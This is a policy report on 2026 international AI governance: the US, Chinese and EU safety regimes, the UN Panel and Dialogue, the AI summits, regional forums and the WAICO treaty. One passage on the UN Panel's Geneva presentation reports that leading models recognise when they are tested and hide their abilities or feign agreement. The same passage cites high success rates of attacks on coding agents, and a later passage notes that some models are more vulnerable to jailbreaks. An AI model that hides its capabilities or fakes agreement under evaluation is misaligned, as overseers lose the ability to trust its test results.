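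In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 government and company documents by hand to find subjects the United States and China could usefully discuss. The two countries' concerns overlapped strongly on reliability and transparency, moderately on dangerous capabilities and testing, and weakly on privacy. Reading documents in full avoids giving too much weight to a word that occurs once, but the American evidence in this study also relies on Executive Order 14110. The current US administration says much less about transparency and more about dangerous capabilities, so dangerous capabilities may now be a better subject for talks than transparency.

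China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that similar safety commitments can also hide political aims. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge that included red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "strong similarity" with safety thinking abroad. But ten of those companies also contributed to China's content standards. A body that helped draft these standards also helped write sample test questions for them, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two recommended none.

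This is good evidence that a Chinese company's "safety test" may be a test of political obedience. The same company may also test for weapons risks or loss of control, so foreign officials who read that a Chinese model has passed a safety test need to know what the testers asked it.

### Other attempts to measure the difference

Several researchers have used software to compare the texts, and most report wide differences. Nizza (2025) found a "profound structural and conceptual divergence" between the AI Act and recent American executive orders, with the European text full of legal terms such as "provider" and "compliance". Part of this divergence comes from the type of document, because a statute for companies and an order to federal agencies would use different words even if their drafters agreed on every risk. *AI regulation in the EU, the US and China* (Prenga, 2024) included Chinese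 documents in a similar study of word frequency and co-occurrence, which has the same limitation.

In Du's dissertation, which counts mentions by theme, binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the Chinese references to regulatory approaches, an emphasis Du describes as overwhelming. This result conflicts with the usual picture of Europe as the home of AI law. However, the count ends in 2024, and it measures how often officials wrote about legislation, not how strict the laws are.

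In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani of Japan's AI Safety Institute tested how reliably language models compare AI safety documents. Five models compared a British research agenda with nine other documents, scoring similarity from 0 to 5 for each of 15 activities, such as testing and data protection. The scores varied substantially with the choice of model. Three human experts also scored two of the document pairs. The experts largely agreed with each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average. A score of 0 could also mean that one document did not mention the activity, which is different from disagreement. The study is a reason for caution about the method, but it cannot settle whether the three use safety to mean the same thing, because none of the ten documents came from China or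 the EU institutions.

A larger sample does not solve this by itself. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes using a language model to classify more than 950 documents by the risks they cover. The most common were governance failures, security weaknesses and lack of transparency. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the collection consists mostly of American government documents in English, and that the classifications tended to include risks the documents barely discussed.

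The closest agreement is probably on frontier models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an Oxford comparison which found that companies' safety frameworks increasingly had the same structure but used different terms. Guo and Zhang found almost the reverse in government texts. There is some of the same agreement in law, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies the EU and California as jurisdictions whose rules cover such frameworks. California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's rules generally leave out.

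*How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) recommends that governments look for narrow technical areas where they need the same thing. The evidence favours this over searching for one definition of safety. China's guidance, the EU's Code of Practice and the American tests all cover cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and an evaluator in any of the three could recognise a model that gives such help. No similar agreement exists on what a chatbot may say about politics or how a company may use AI to choose staff.

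The table sets out the three programmes as they stand in December 2026, using the same five questions for each.

| Question | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it cover? | Prohibited content, discrimination and harm to minors; weapons and loss of control mainly in guidance | Cyberattacks under the June 2026 order; also biological and chemical weapons in CAISI's tests | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights; for frontier models, also weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
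| Whose safety does it protect? | Users, the public and the political system | The country, especially its critical infrastructure | People whom AI systems affect in the EU |
| Who must act? | Mainly companies that offer AI to the public | Federal agencies; developers mostly by agreement | Mainly providers, with fewer duties for organisations that use the systems |
| What is binding? | Security assessments, registration, labelling and the rules on AI companions | Orders to agencies, export controls on named models and some state laws | Bans and duties for general-purpose models now; most high-risk duties from December 2027 |
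| How does anyone check compliance? | Providers test answers against a question bank and register with the regulator | The government tests models by agreement and publishes little | Providers assess most high-risk systems themselves; the AI Office can inspect frontier models and fine developers |

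## Where governments talk: the United Nations, the summits and the regional forums

Governments that disagree about what AI safety means still meet to discuss it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six weeks in mid-2026 that included a G7 summit in France, the first UN dialogue on AI in Geneva and China's AI conference in Shanghai. Nobody at these meetings can order a company to change or withdraw a model. But delegates can agree on which risks need attention and ask each other for information, and countries without a large AI company get a chance to speak.

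### The Panel and the Dialogue

The UN's work is based on General Assembly resolution 79/325, which member states adopted by consensus in August 2025. The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which collects and assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss that evidence and their own policies with companies, researchers and campaigners. Both deal only with civilian AI.

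The Panel's 40 members come from every region and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. They present a report to the Dialogue each year, and the Panel plans shorter briefs between reports on subjects such as child safety. The first report contains no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs thought giving advice would politicise the Panel's work on evidence.

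Neither body can bind a state, because the UN Charter lets the General Assembly only recommend policies to governments, and the Assembly cannot give a panel or a conference more power than it has itself. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's purpose, which is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and hold open discussions. Governments do not negotiate a closing text. The two ambassadors who chair the meeting write a summary on their own authority, and any government can ignore it.

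The Dialogue may also be short-lived. Its second session is due in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first session took place on 6–7 July 2026. The organisers grouped the resolution's topics under four themes, according to the United Nations website: AI's opportunities and effects on society; divides in skills, computing power and access; safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with ways to make different countries' rules compatible; and human rights, together with transparency and human oversight.

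All 193 UN members could take part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. CADE counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives higher figures of 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, perhaps because they include people who registered but did not come.

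The format left little room for bargaining, since most ministers had three minutes to speak before the organisers switched off the microphone. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the opening session, shows that the Republic of Congo's foreign minister was cut off while speaking of "global consensus".

Earlier consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups, including companies, researchers and campaigners, put safety first. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so it makes sense that they ask first for the skills and computers to use AI at all.

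#### Guterres's four priorities

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the session with four priorities. On safety, he asked for common minimum standards and evaluation methods for frontier systems. A patchwork of incompatible rules, he said, "protects no one". He spent most of this part of his speech on children and proposed that AI companies pledge to test, with independent oversight, any system that a child can reach. They would also pledge to prevent the system from making sexual images of children and to ensure that it connects a child in distress with a person who can help.

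On human rights, Guterres wanted people to make the final decision wherever the stakes are high, as in courts, hospitals and policing. He used "capacity" to mean skills, data and affordable computing for developing countries, and he is proposing a fund for these. He used "transparency" to refer to environmental impact, asking companies to disclose how much carbon, water and land their systems use, though in AI policy the word normally refers to how a model works or how its developer tested it.

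#### The Panel on safeguards

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, and Panel members then presented it in Geneva. Bengio told delegates that no known technique can guarantee that an AI system will follow human instructions, norms or laws. Leading models can also recognise when they are being tested and hide their abilities or pretend to agree with the tester, which makes test results harder to trust.

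One of the other members said that safety checks depend on what developers choose to reveal, because outsiders rarely carry out rigorous audits. Another cited studies in which up to 84 percent of attacks on working coding agents succeeded. The capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, and methods of control are not keeping up.

These were only the findings that all 40 members could accept. Ressa called them "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also told ministers that most of their countries could not yet test, audit or govern these systems on their own terms. Safety and capacity are therefore less separate than the consultations suggested, since a government without skilled testers has to take a developer's word that a model is safe.

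The Panel's members wrote the report in about six weeks, and they acknowledged that much of their evidence comes from rich countries and English-speaking settings. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the Panel's independence. Members do not represent their employers, but Ressa mentioned that some come from industry, and people who work for AI companies have an interest in how governments interpret the evidence. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* says a fuller report will follow in 2027.

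The Panel withheld advice, but Guterres was free to give it. When the Panel's report came out, he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

#### What governments said

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland. Tanner and colleagues report that she emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. This was a modest delegation for the country with the most advanced AI industry, but the United States had voted against appointing the Panel five months earlier and could have sent no one.

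The EU gave the Panel its strongest support. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for "a credible, independent scientific baseline" and warned of a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technical advances regardless of the consequences. He based the EU's approach on international human rights law and called on governments to promptly share information about frontier AI. He discussed European supercomputers and an "AI-first" economic policy for several paragraphs before turning to the risks.

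China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, made three proposals: an equal right for all countries to develop AI, cooperation on open-source models, and joint work on governance. Safety came up only in the third, as something to balance with development. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). China's 2023 initiative had used sovereignty mainly to defend each government's right to make its own rules. Jia applied it to the choice of supplier, which will appeal to countries under American pressure to avoid Chinese technology.

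Developing countries spoke mostly through groups. The Group of 77 and China, their main bloc at the UN, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". A smaller group for AI capacity building, led by China and Zambia, made one of the session's more practical safety proposals when it asked countries to share risk assessment tools and safety test data. It also wanted AI suppliers to obey the laws of every country where people use their products, especially on data and information security. That demand would cover content controls as well as protection against hackers.

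EJIL:Talk! found no mention of human rights in either group's statement or in those of Japan and Türkiye, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all based AI policy on human rights law. A Uruguayan diplomat had read out the Group of 77's statement, so its omission of human rights reflects what the bloc could agree on, and individual members may care more about them than the joint text suggests.

#### The co-chairs' summary

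The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

1. AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
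3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safe and secure AI was one of the session's four themes but is not one of these four areas. Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. If so, the governments in Geneva had not yet agreed to follow it.

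Child safety is the one area where governments can agree without settling their arguments about political content, military power or market access. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies it as the theme that stood out in the summary, and China, the EU and the White House have all adopted or proposed protections for children.

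The Center on International Cooperation expects the next co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. This is a harder task than their predecessors had, because governments will have to agree on shared wording. The session will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both UN bodies.

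### Four summits and their declarations

In a separate series of AI summits outside the UN, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, South Korea the AI Seoul Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit. The names suggest a change of subject, and the leaders' declarations also changed.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | What leaders agreed on safety | What they added | Who stayed out |
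|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared research on risks, and national policies based on it | No government that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity are "inter-related goals" | Cooperation between AI safety institutes | China, which was not at the leaders' session |
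| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, and the EU | AI should be safe, among several other qualities | Access, jobs, competition and the environment | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Secure and trusted AI is one of seven themes | Access to computing, skills and AI for science | No leading AI power |

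At Bletchley, governments focused on the most capable models and mentioned cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They wrote that companies developing such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and named safety testing as one way to meet it. China and the United States both signed the declaration. No later leaders' text from these summits has both a warning this clear and the signatures of both countries.

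The Seoul text had fewer signatories but more practical content. In an annex to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the governments said they intended to help their safety institutes work together, which might involve sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, and creating tests jointly. Phrases such as "may include" and "as appropriate" let each government decide how much to do. The annex also limits the institutes' work to "commercially and publicly available" systems, which excludes models that a company keeps for its own use, as Chinese and EU law largely do.

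In their Paris declaration, leaders praised the first two summits for their work on safety and took note of the voluntary promises companies had made there. Most of the rest of the declaration was about spreading AI's benefits, protecting jobs, preventing a few firms from dominating the market, and limiting AI's energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign, but their complaints differed. Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech. Britain said the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

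The US return in New Delhi did not reflect a change of principle. The leaders' statement was voluntary, and AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the head of the US delegation rejected global governance of AI just before the statement was due.

Safety became less prominent in these declarations over time. The warning of catastrophe disappeared after Bletchley, and by New Delhi safety was one of seven themes. Leaders also began to count a country's exclusion from AI as a harm, alongside the damage that AI might do. That is a reasonable concern for India, whose citizens may lose more in the near future from expensive or unsuitable AI than from a rogue model. But the two harms need different remedies, because making a model cheaper to use does not show whether it is dangerous.

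Leaders wrote less about frontier risk probably more because of the hosts' priorities than because of the growing number of signatories. The host chooses the theme and leads the drafting, and the Bletchley group was already large and included both China and the United States. Declarations are also a poor guide to practice. During the same period, the EU was putting its rules on frontier models into force and the AI safety institutes were continuing their tests.

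Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva from 21 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN Dialogue in New York. The Swiss minister told the July session that the summit should help connect the bodies that set AI standards.

### What smaller forums ask of their members

#### The G7 and the OECD

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is the only one of these forums with a regular reporting system for AI companies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it began the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy economies, now runs the reporting framework. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, protect their models, manage incidents and mark AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

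Because companies answer the same questions, outsiders can compare them and notice when one stops doing something it had reported before. But companies choose whether to take part and how much to reveal, and the OECD does not verify their answers. Officials updated the framework in May 2026 to draw on more sources of data. They are also encouraging companies to describe incidents using the OECD's existing categories.

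The framework seems to have little support from the G7's leaders. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the texts from the leaders' June meeting in Évian, France. The leaders discussed child safety, supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. They also had a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, which gave those companies better access than most governments had.

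#### BRICS

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a separate leaders' statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders called for global rules centred on the UN and defended each country's right to regulate AI and data under its own laws. They also asked for fairer access to the technology and more cooperation on open-source AI.

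The BRICS leaders' statement asks members for diplomatic support but does not require them to report on their companies, test models or notify each other of accidents. It recognises risks such as bias and disinformation but leaves each government to deal with them at home. Much of the text resembles China's 2023 initiative. Brazil and India have their own reasons to want the same things as China, since both have large populations and depend heavily on foreign models.

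#### APEC

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) brings together 21 economies, including the United States and China, and works through voluntary commitments. Its leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026–2030 that aims to use AI for economic growth, innovation and resilience (APEC, 2025). Business Recorder noted that the leaders did not mention AI regulation at the meeting where they adopted it.

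Safety had a larger place at an APEC forum in Chengdu in July 2026. Guangming Online's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026) reproduces the closing statement, whose first priority is the *anquan* development and deployment of AI. APEC's English announcement translates *anquan* as "secure". Members encourage AI development that puts *anquan* first, but the activities under this heading are exchanges of experience on reliable infrastructure and the free movement of data across borders, with no mention of tests for dangerous abilities.

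The statement reads like a compromise. Members praise "market-oriented" policies, a phrase that suits Washington, and promise to spread AI's benefits to everyone, as Beijing often does. They also support open-source models whose developers use strong safeguards. The safeguards condition is a small but real agreement on safety, since the leading open models come from China.

APEC's leaders returned to economic subjects in Shenzhen. Xinhua reports that on 19 November they adopted the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026) and the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), which addresses how digital technology can support jobs.

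#### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, governments would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

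Disclosure and independent checks would address two of the weaknesses the Panel described in Geneva. Burnham has not said who would do the checks or what would happen to a country that ignored them. He also wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so Britain may be asking others for commitments it has not yet required of its own developers.

### One forum for everyone or several small ones

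Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues defended small groups in 2025 because such groups can act quickly, while Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a system centred on the UN. The 2026 meetings offer some evidence for both views.

The best argument for a universal forum is that people can be harmed by an AI system their government had no part in approving. At the UN, every country takes part on formally equal terms. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as an attempt to move influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion held after the Geneva session, in which several experts thought the session had given poorer countries their first real opportunity to shape global AI governance.

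The UN's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but, as the Center on International Cooperation points out, also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept. The four areas of convergence are vague, and none specifies what a developer should do before releasing a model. The G7's reporting framework has many faults, but it produces documents that a researcher can check against a company's conduct.

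Small groups also have a practical advantage in testing. Detailed results can show an attacker how to misuse a model, so a government will share them only with partners it trusts, not with a meeting of 163 delegations.

Countries usually form small groups with their friends, which can exclude countries whose participation is needed. The Panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. An agreement on frontier models that omits either country would leave a large part of the problem unaddressed. The G7 and the Seoul signatories do not include China, while BRICS and the new World AI Cooperation Organization do not include the United States. The UN, APEC and the G20 include both, but so far their members have agreed on little about frontier safety beyond general principles.

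Pax Silica, an American-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025, may widen this gap. Its members cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and 24 had signed its declaration by late June 2026. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a joint statement in favour of growth through AI. The experts worried that Pax Silica and China's organisation together would encourage governments to see AI policy as a choice between two camps. They also heard that many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances about access to American models after the ban on Fable 5.

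Countries have not divided neatly between forums so far. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue. The EU also belongs to Pax Silica and is one of the UN Panel's strongest supporters. Governments evidently see advantages in taking part in several forums at once, and smaller countries may do so to avoid depending on a single power.

One of the experts suggested that the UN coordinate existing groups rather than replace them. The Panel could, for example, use the companies' OECD reports as evidence, and countries outside the G7 could learn at the Dialogue what those reports contain. Coordination is more realistic than a world regulator and would cost little, but it would still depend on cooperation from groups that the UN cannot command and on companies that decide for themselves what to disclose.

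The experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. The Manchester Compact will face the same difficulty. The Trump administration might accept a general promise that humans will keep control of AI, as it accepted the New Delhi declaration. Washington and Beijing would find independent checks harder to accept, because Washington keeps its own tests secret and Beijing has never offered to let foreigners inspect Chinese models.

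## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its founding treaty

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a founding treaty, whereas the UN Dialogue, the AI summits and the G7's reporting system rest on resolutions or declarations. Twenty-nine governments signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened in Geneva. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organisation a year earlier. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not a UN agency, although Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing.

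The treaty provides for a budget, a permanent staff and a way of taking decisions, none of which the summits have. How much WAICO can do for safety depends on the tasks its members give it.

### Purposes and functions

Magliveras has described the treaty's main articles. Article 2 sets four purposes:

1. Develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all.
2. Expand international cooperation and create open, fair and non-discriminatory conditions for AI's development.
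3. Narrow the gap between countries by making AI technologies and services easier to obtain.
4. Deal jointly with AI's risks, challenges and effects, and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 lists the functions through which WAICO is to pursue them:

1. Run a platform that matches supply and demand among members.
2. Build members' capacity to use AI.
3. Align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice.
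4. Support joint science and open-source development.
5. Promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work.
6. Cooperate with other international organisations.

One of WAICO's four purposes is to address risk, but none of its functions directly matches that purpose. Nobody at WAICO is assigned to test models, inspect developers or collect incident reports. The third function comes closest, because members could use it to agree on how developers should test a model. Members would still have to run the tests themselves or trust the developers' results. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute lists safeguards among the agency's functions, and its inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

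Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants software that reads chest X-rays, and WAICO's platform connects the ministry with a Brazilian company that sells it. If the software was trained on X-rays from patients and machines unlike Zambia's, it may miss cases of tuberculosis. The treaty doesn't make anyone at WAICO responsible for checking this before hospitals start using the software.

The members could fill the gap without amending the treaty, because WAICO's Council may set up subsidiary bodies and a testing group would fit the fourth purpose. The early plans do not include such a group. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three work priorities: capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. It mentions risk only among the organisation's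 general aims.

Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, the same limit the UN sets for its Panel and Dialogue. This presumably made the treaty easier to sign for governments that want no outside discussion of their weapons. The limit will be hard to apply to general-purpose models, because a hospital can maintain its records with the same coding model that an army uses to search for flaws in an enemy's networks.

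### Members and ratifications

The first 29 signatories came mostly from Asia and Africa, and included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya, South Africa and Serbia. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day. By 9 November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number of "founding members" at 38, but did not name the latest.

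SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Based on ordinary population figures, their share of the world's population is closer to 40 percent, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the people in those countries.

India, which hosted the February summit, was not among the 37, and neither were Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. All three belong to BRICS, which counts against a suggestion from the BRICS Expert Council in Russia, cited by Magliveras, that WAICO is an offshoot of that group. Magliveras expects the EU never to join, if only because it already has binding rules on AI, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since China has binding rules too. Governments can sign both the WAICO treaty and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Georgia, one of the 37, had already signed the convention, according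 to the Dutch Treaty Database.

Under Article 15, the treaty takes effect after three ratifications. Until then, "founding member" is only a title. China ratified first, when its legislature's standing committee approved the treaty on 6 November. Russia's government accepted the treaty in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Unless another government has ratified with less publicity, WAICO needs one more approval before it legally exists.

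Any other state may apply later, and the Council decides on the application. The treaty sets no conditions on a country's political system or its AI laws. A member can leave with at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes.

### The Council and the voting rule

The treaty creates only two organs. The Council of members meets every year and makes the decisions, and the Secretariat carries them out. Members elect a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the treaty does not specify the chairperson's powers. According to SESEC, the Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, which would let the United States or the EU follow the organisation's work without joining. SESEC does not mention observer status for companies or campaign groups.

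A Council meeting needs a quorum of two thirds of all members. Those present first try to reach consensus. If they exhaust every effort to do so and fail, two thirds of the members "present and voting" can adopt a decision.

With 29 members, at least 20 must attend to make up two thirds. If all 20 vote, a proposal needs 14 votes to reach two thirds. With three members, two must attend and both must vote in favour.

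| Members that have ratified | Quorum | Votes needed at the quorum if all vote | Votes needed at the quorum if one abstains | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three. He seems to have rounded down, since 13 out of 20 is 65 percent and one out of two is 50 percent, both less than two thirds.

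His figures would be correct if one of the members present abstained. The UN General Assembly does not count countries that abstain as "voting", and WAICO may adopt the same convention in its rules of procedure. With 20 members present and one abstention, 19 vote and 13 votes are enough. If eight of the 20 abstained, eight votes would be enough to pass a decision for an organisation of 29 countries.

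Each member appears to have one vote, so Lesotho's would count as much as China's, and the voting rule gives China no veto. At a full meeting of 29 members, ten could block a proposal. These rules protect smaller countries, but the protection depends on how many ratify.

Magliveras worries that an organisation with three members would in practice be an arrangement between two. The order of ratification makes this a practical problem. If one more country joined China and Russia and the Council met at once, China and Russia could outvote the newcomer on the rules of procedure and on how much each member pays. Countries that ratified later would inherit those decisions. But China has good reason to wait for a larger group, because a Council of three could hardly claim to represent the developing world.

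### Funding

Members will pay an annual contribution on a scale that the Council sets. The scale starts from the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates mail between countries, which has ten classes and an extra one for its least developed members. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and its ability to pay. Magliveras finds the reason for choosing the postal model unclear. One possible advantage is that many governments already have a contribution class, which could shorten arguments about who should pay most.

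WAICO can also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn income from joint projects. Magliveras takes the latter to mean that WAICO could sell services to members or outsiders.

Company contributions create a conflict of interest, because a business that sells AI could help pay for the platform that introduces buyers to sellers. The treaty requires the Council to approve each contribution and bars contributions from restricting, distorting or changing WAICO's purposes and functions. But it creates no separate body to investigate complaints, so the Council would have to enforce that ban against donors it had approved.

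### A voice for developing countries or a channel for China

Chinese officials present WAICO as a remedy for unequal representation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said WAICO answers the call of the Global South, meaning the developing countries. In November the state newspaper Economic Daily described AI governance as slow and fragmented, with developing countries badly under-represented. Guterres gave the argument some support in Shanghai, where he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

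The complaint is reasonable, because most developing countries had no part in writing the G7's code for AI companies or the Seoul Declaration. But the UN Dialogue already gives every state a seat, so WAICO adds only a vote on a budget and a work programme. A Kenyan minister could help decide what WAICO spends on training, but would gain no say over how OpenAI tests its models, because the United States is not a member. The functions in Article 3 would not entitle the minister to see a Chinese developer's tests either.

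Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, believes WAICO will make state control of information seem normal. He makes his argument in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia. An international organisation brings officials together, trains them, coordinates research and sets technical standards. Over time, Caster argues, other people come to see its habits as good practice, and its members promote them in more influential forums. WAICO could therefore matter without replacing any existing institution.

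Caster also points to a paper on cyber governance that China presented at the UN in the same week. The paper defends "cyber sovereignty" and each state's right to choose its own AI technologies, which China's ambassador also defended in Geneva. He believes that in practice this means deferring to governments that censor information. Serbia's membership particularly troubles him because it gives China's alternative to rights-based rules the support of a European country.

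The treaty gives Caster's argument some support. As Magliveras summarises them, its purposes and functions do not mention human rights, and SESEC reports that WAICO will respect national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations. But WAICO says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting human rights, so a member that wanted to raise them could cite the Charter. Caster is also predicting the effect of courses and standards that WAICO has not yet produced, and he accepts that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

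On present evidence, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, calls WAICO an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it may be a mistake to see it mainly as a body that sets norms. China would gain more partners, more support for its positions at the UN and more openings for its technology. In her view, Chinese standards may spread through equipment and models without a written agreement.

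For example, a city might buy a Chinese traffic management system and store its data in that system's format. When the city later buys cameras, it might require them to be compatible. A supplier from another country would then have to follow the Chinese standard to win the contract, even though no government had voted for it. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

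This kind of dependence is weaker with China's open models than with a closed service, because a government can keep running its own copy if relations with Beijing deteriorate. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, sees open weights as China's way of making its models the global default. But she questions whether the companies developing them can earn enough to keep competing, because anyone can offer a model whose weights are public, which keeps prices low.

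Blablová adds that the United States has made China look like the steadier partner by briefly requiring export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. She also thinks WAICO could protect users in countries that cannot test AI models themselves by pushing Chinese developers towards stricter tests. Studies have found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable to jailbreaks than comparable Western ones, and these Chinese models are spreading quickly in such countries. To push for stricter tests, the Council would probably have to create the testing body that the treaty omits.

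The record since August is short, but it fits Blablová's description better than Caster's. Apart from the new member and the two approvals, the main news has been a promise by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, on 9 November, to get the organisation running and to concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, named no projects and gave no budget or date for a first Council meeting. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered in July to host that meeting in Astana (Bland, 2026, *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting*). The more definite promises from Shanghai, such as Xi's offer of training for developing countries, are commitments by China, which can carry them out whether or not WAICO ever meets.

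## Joint testing, shared science and warnings of incidents

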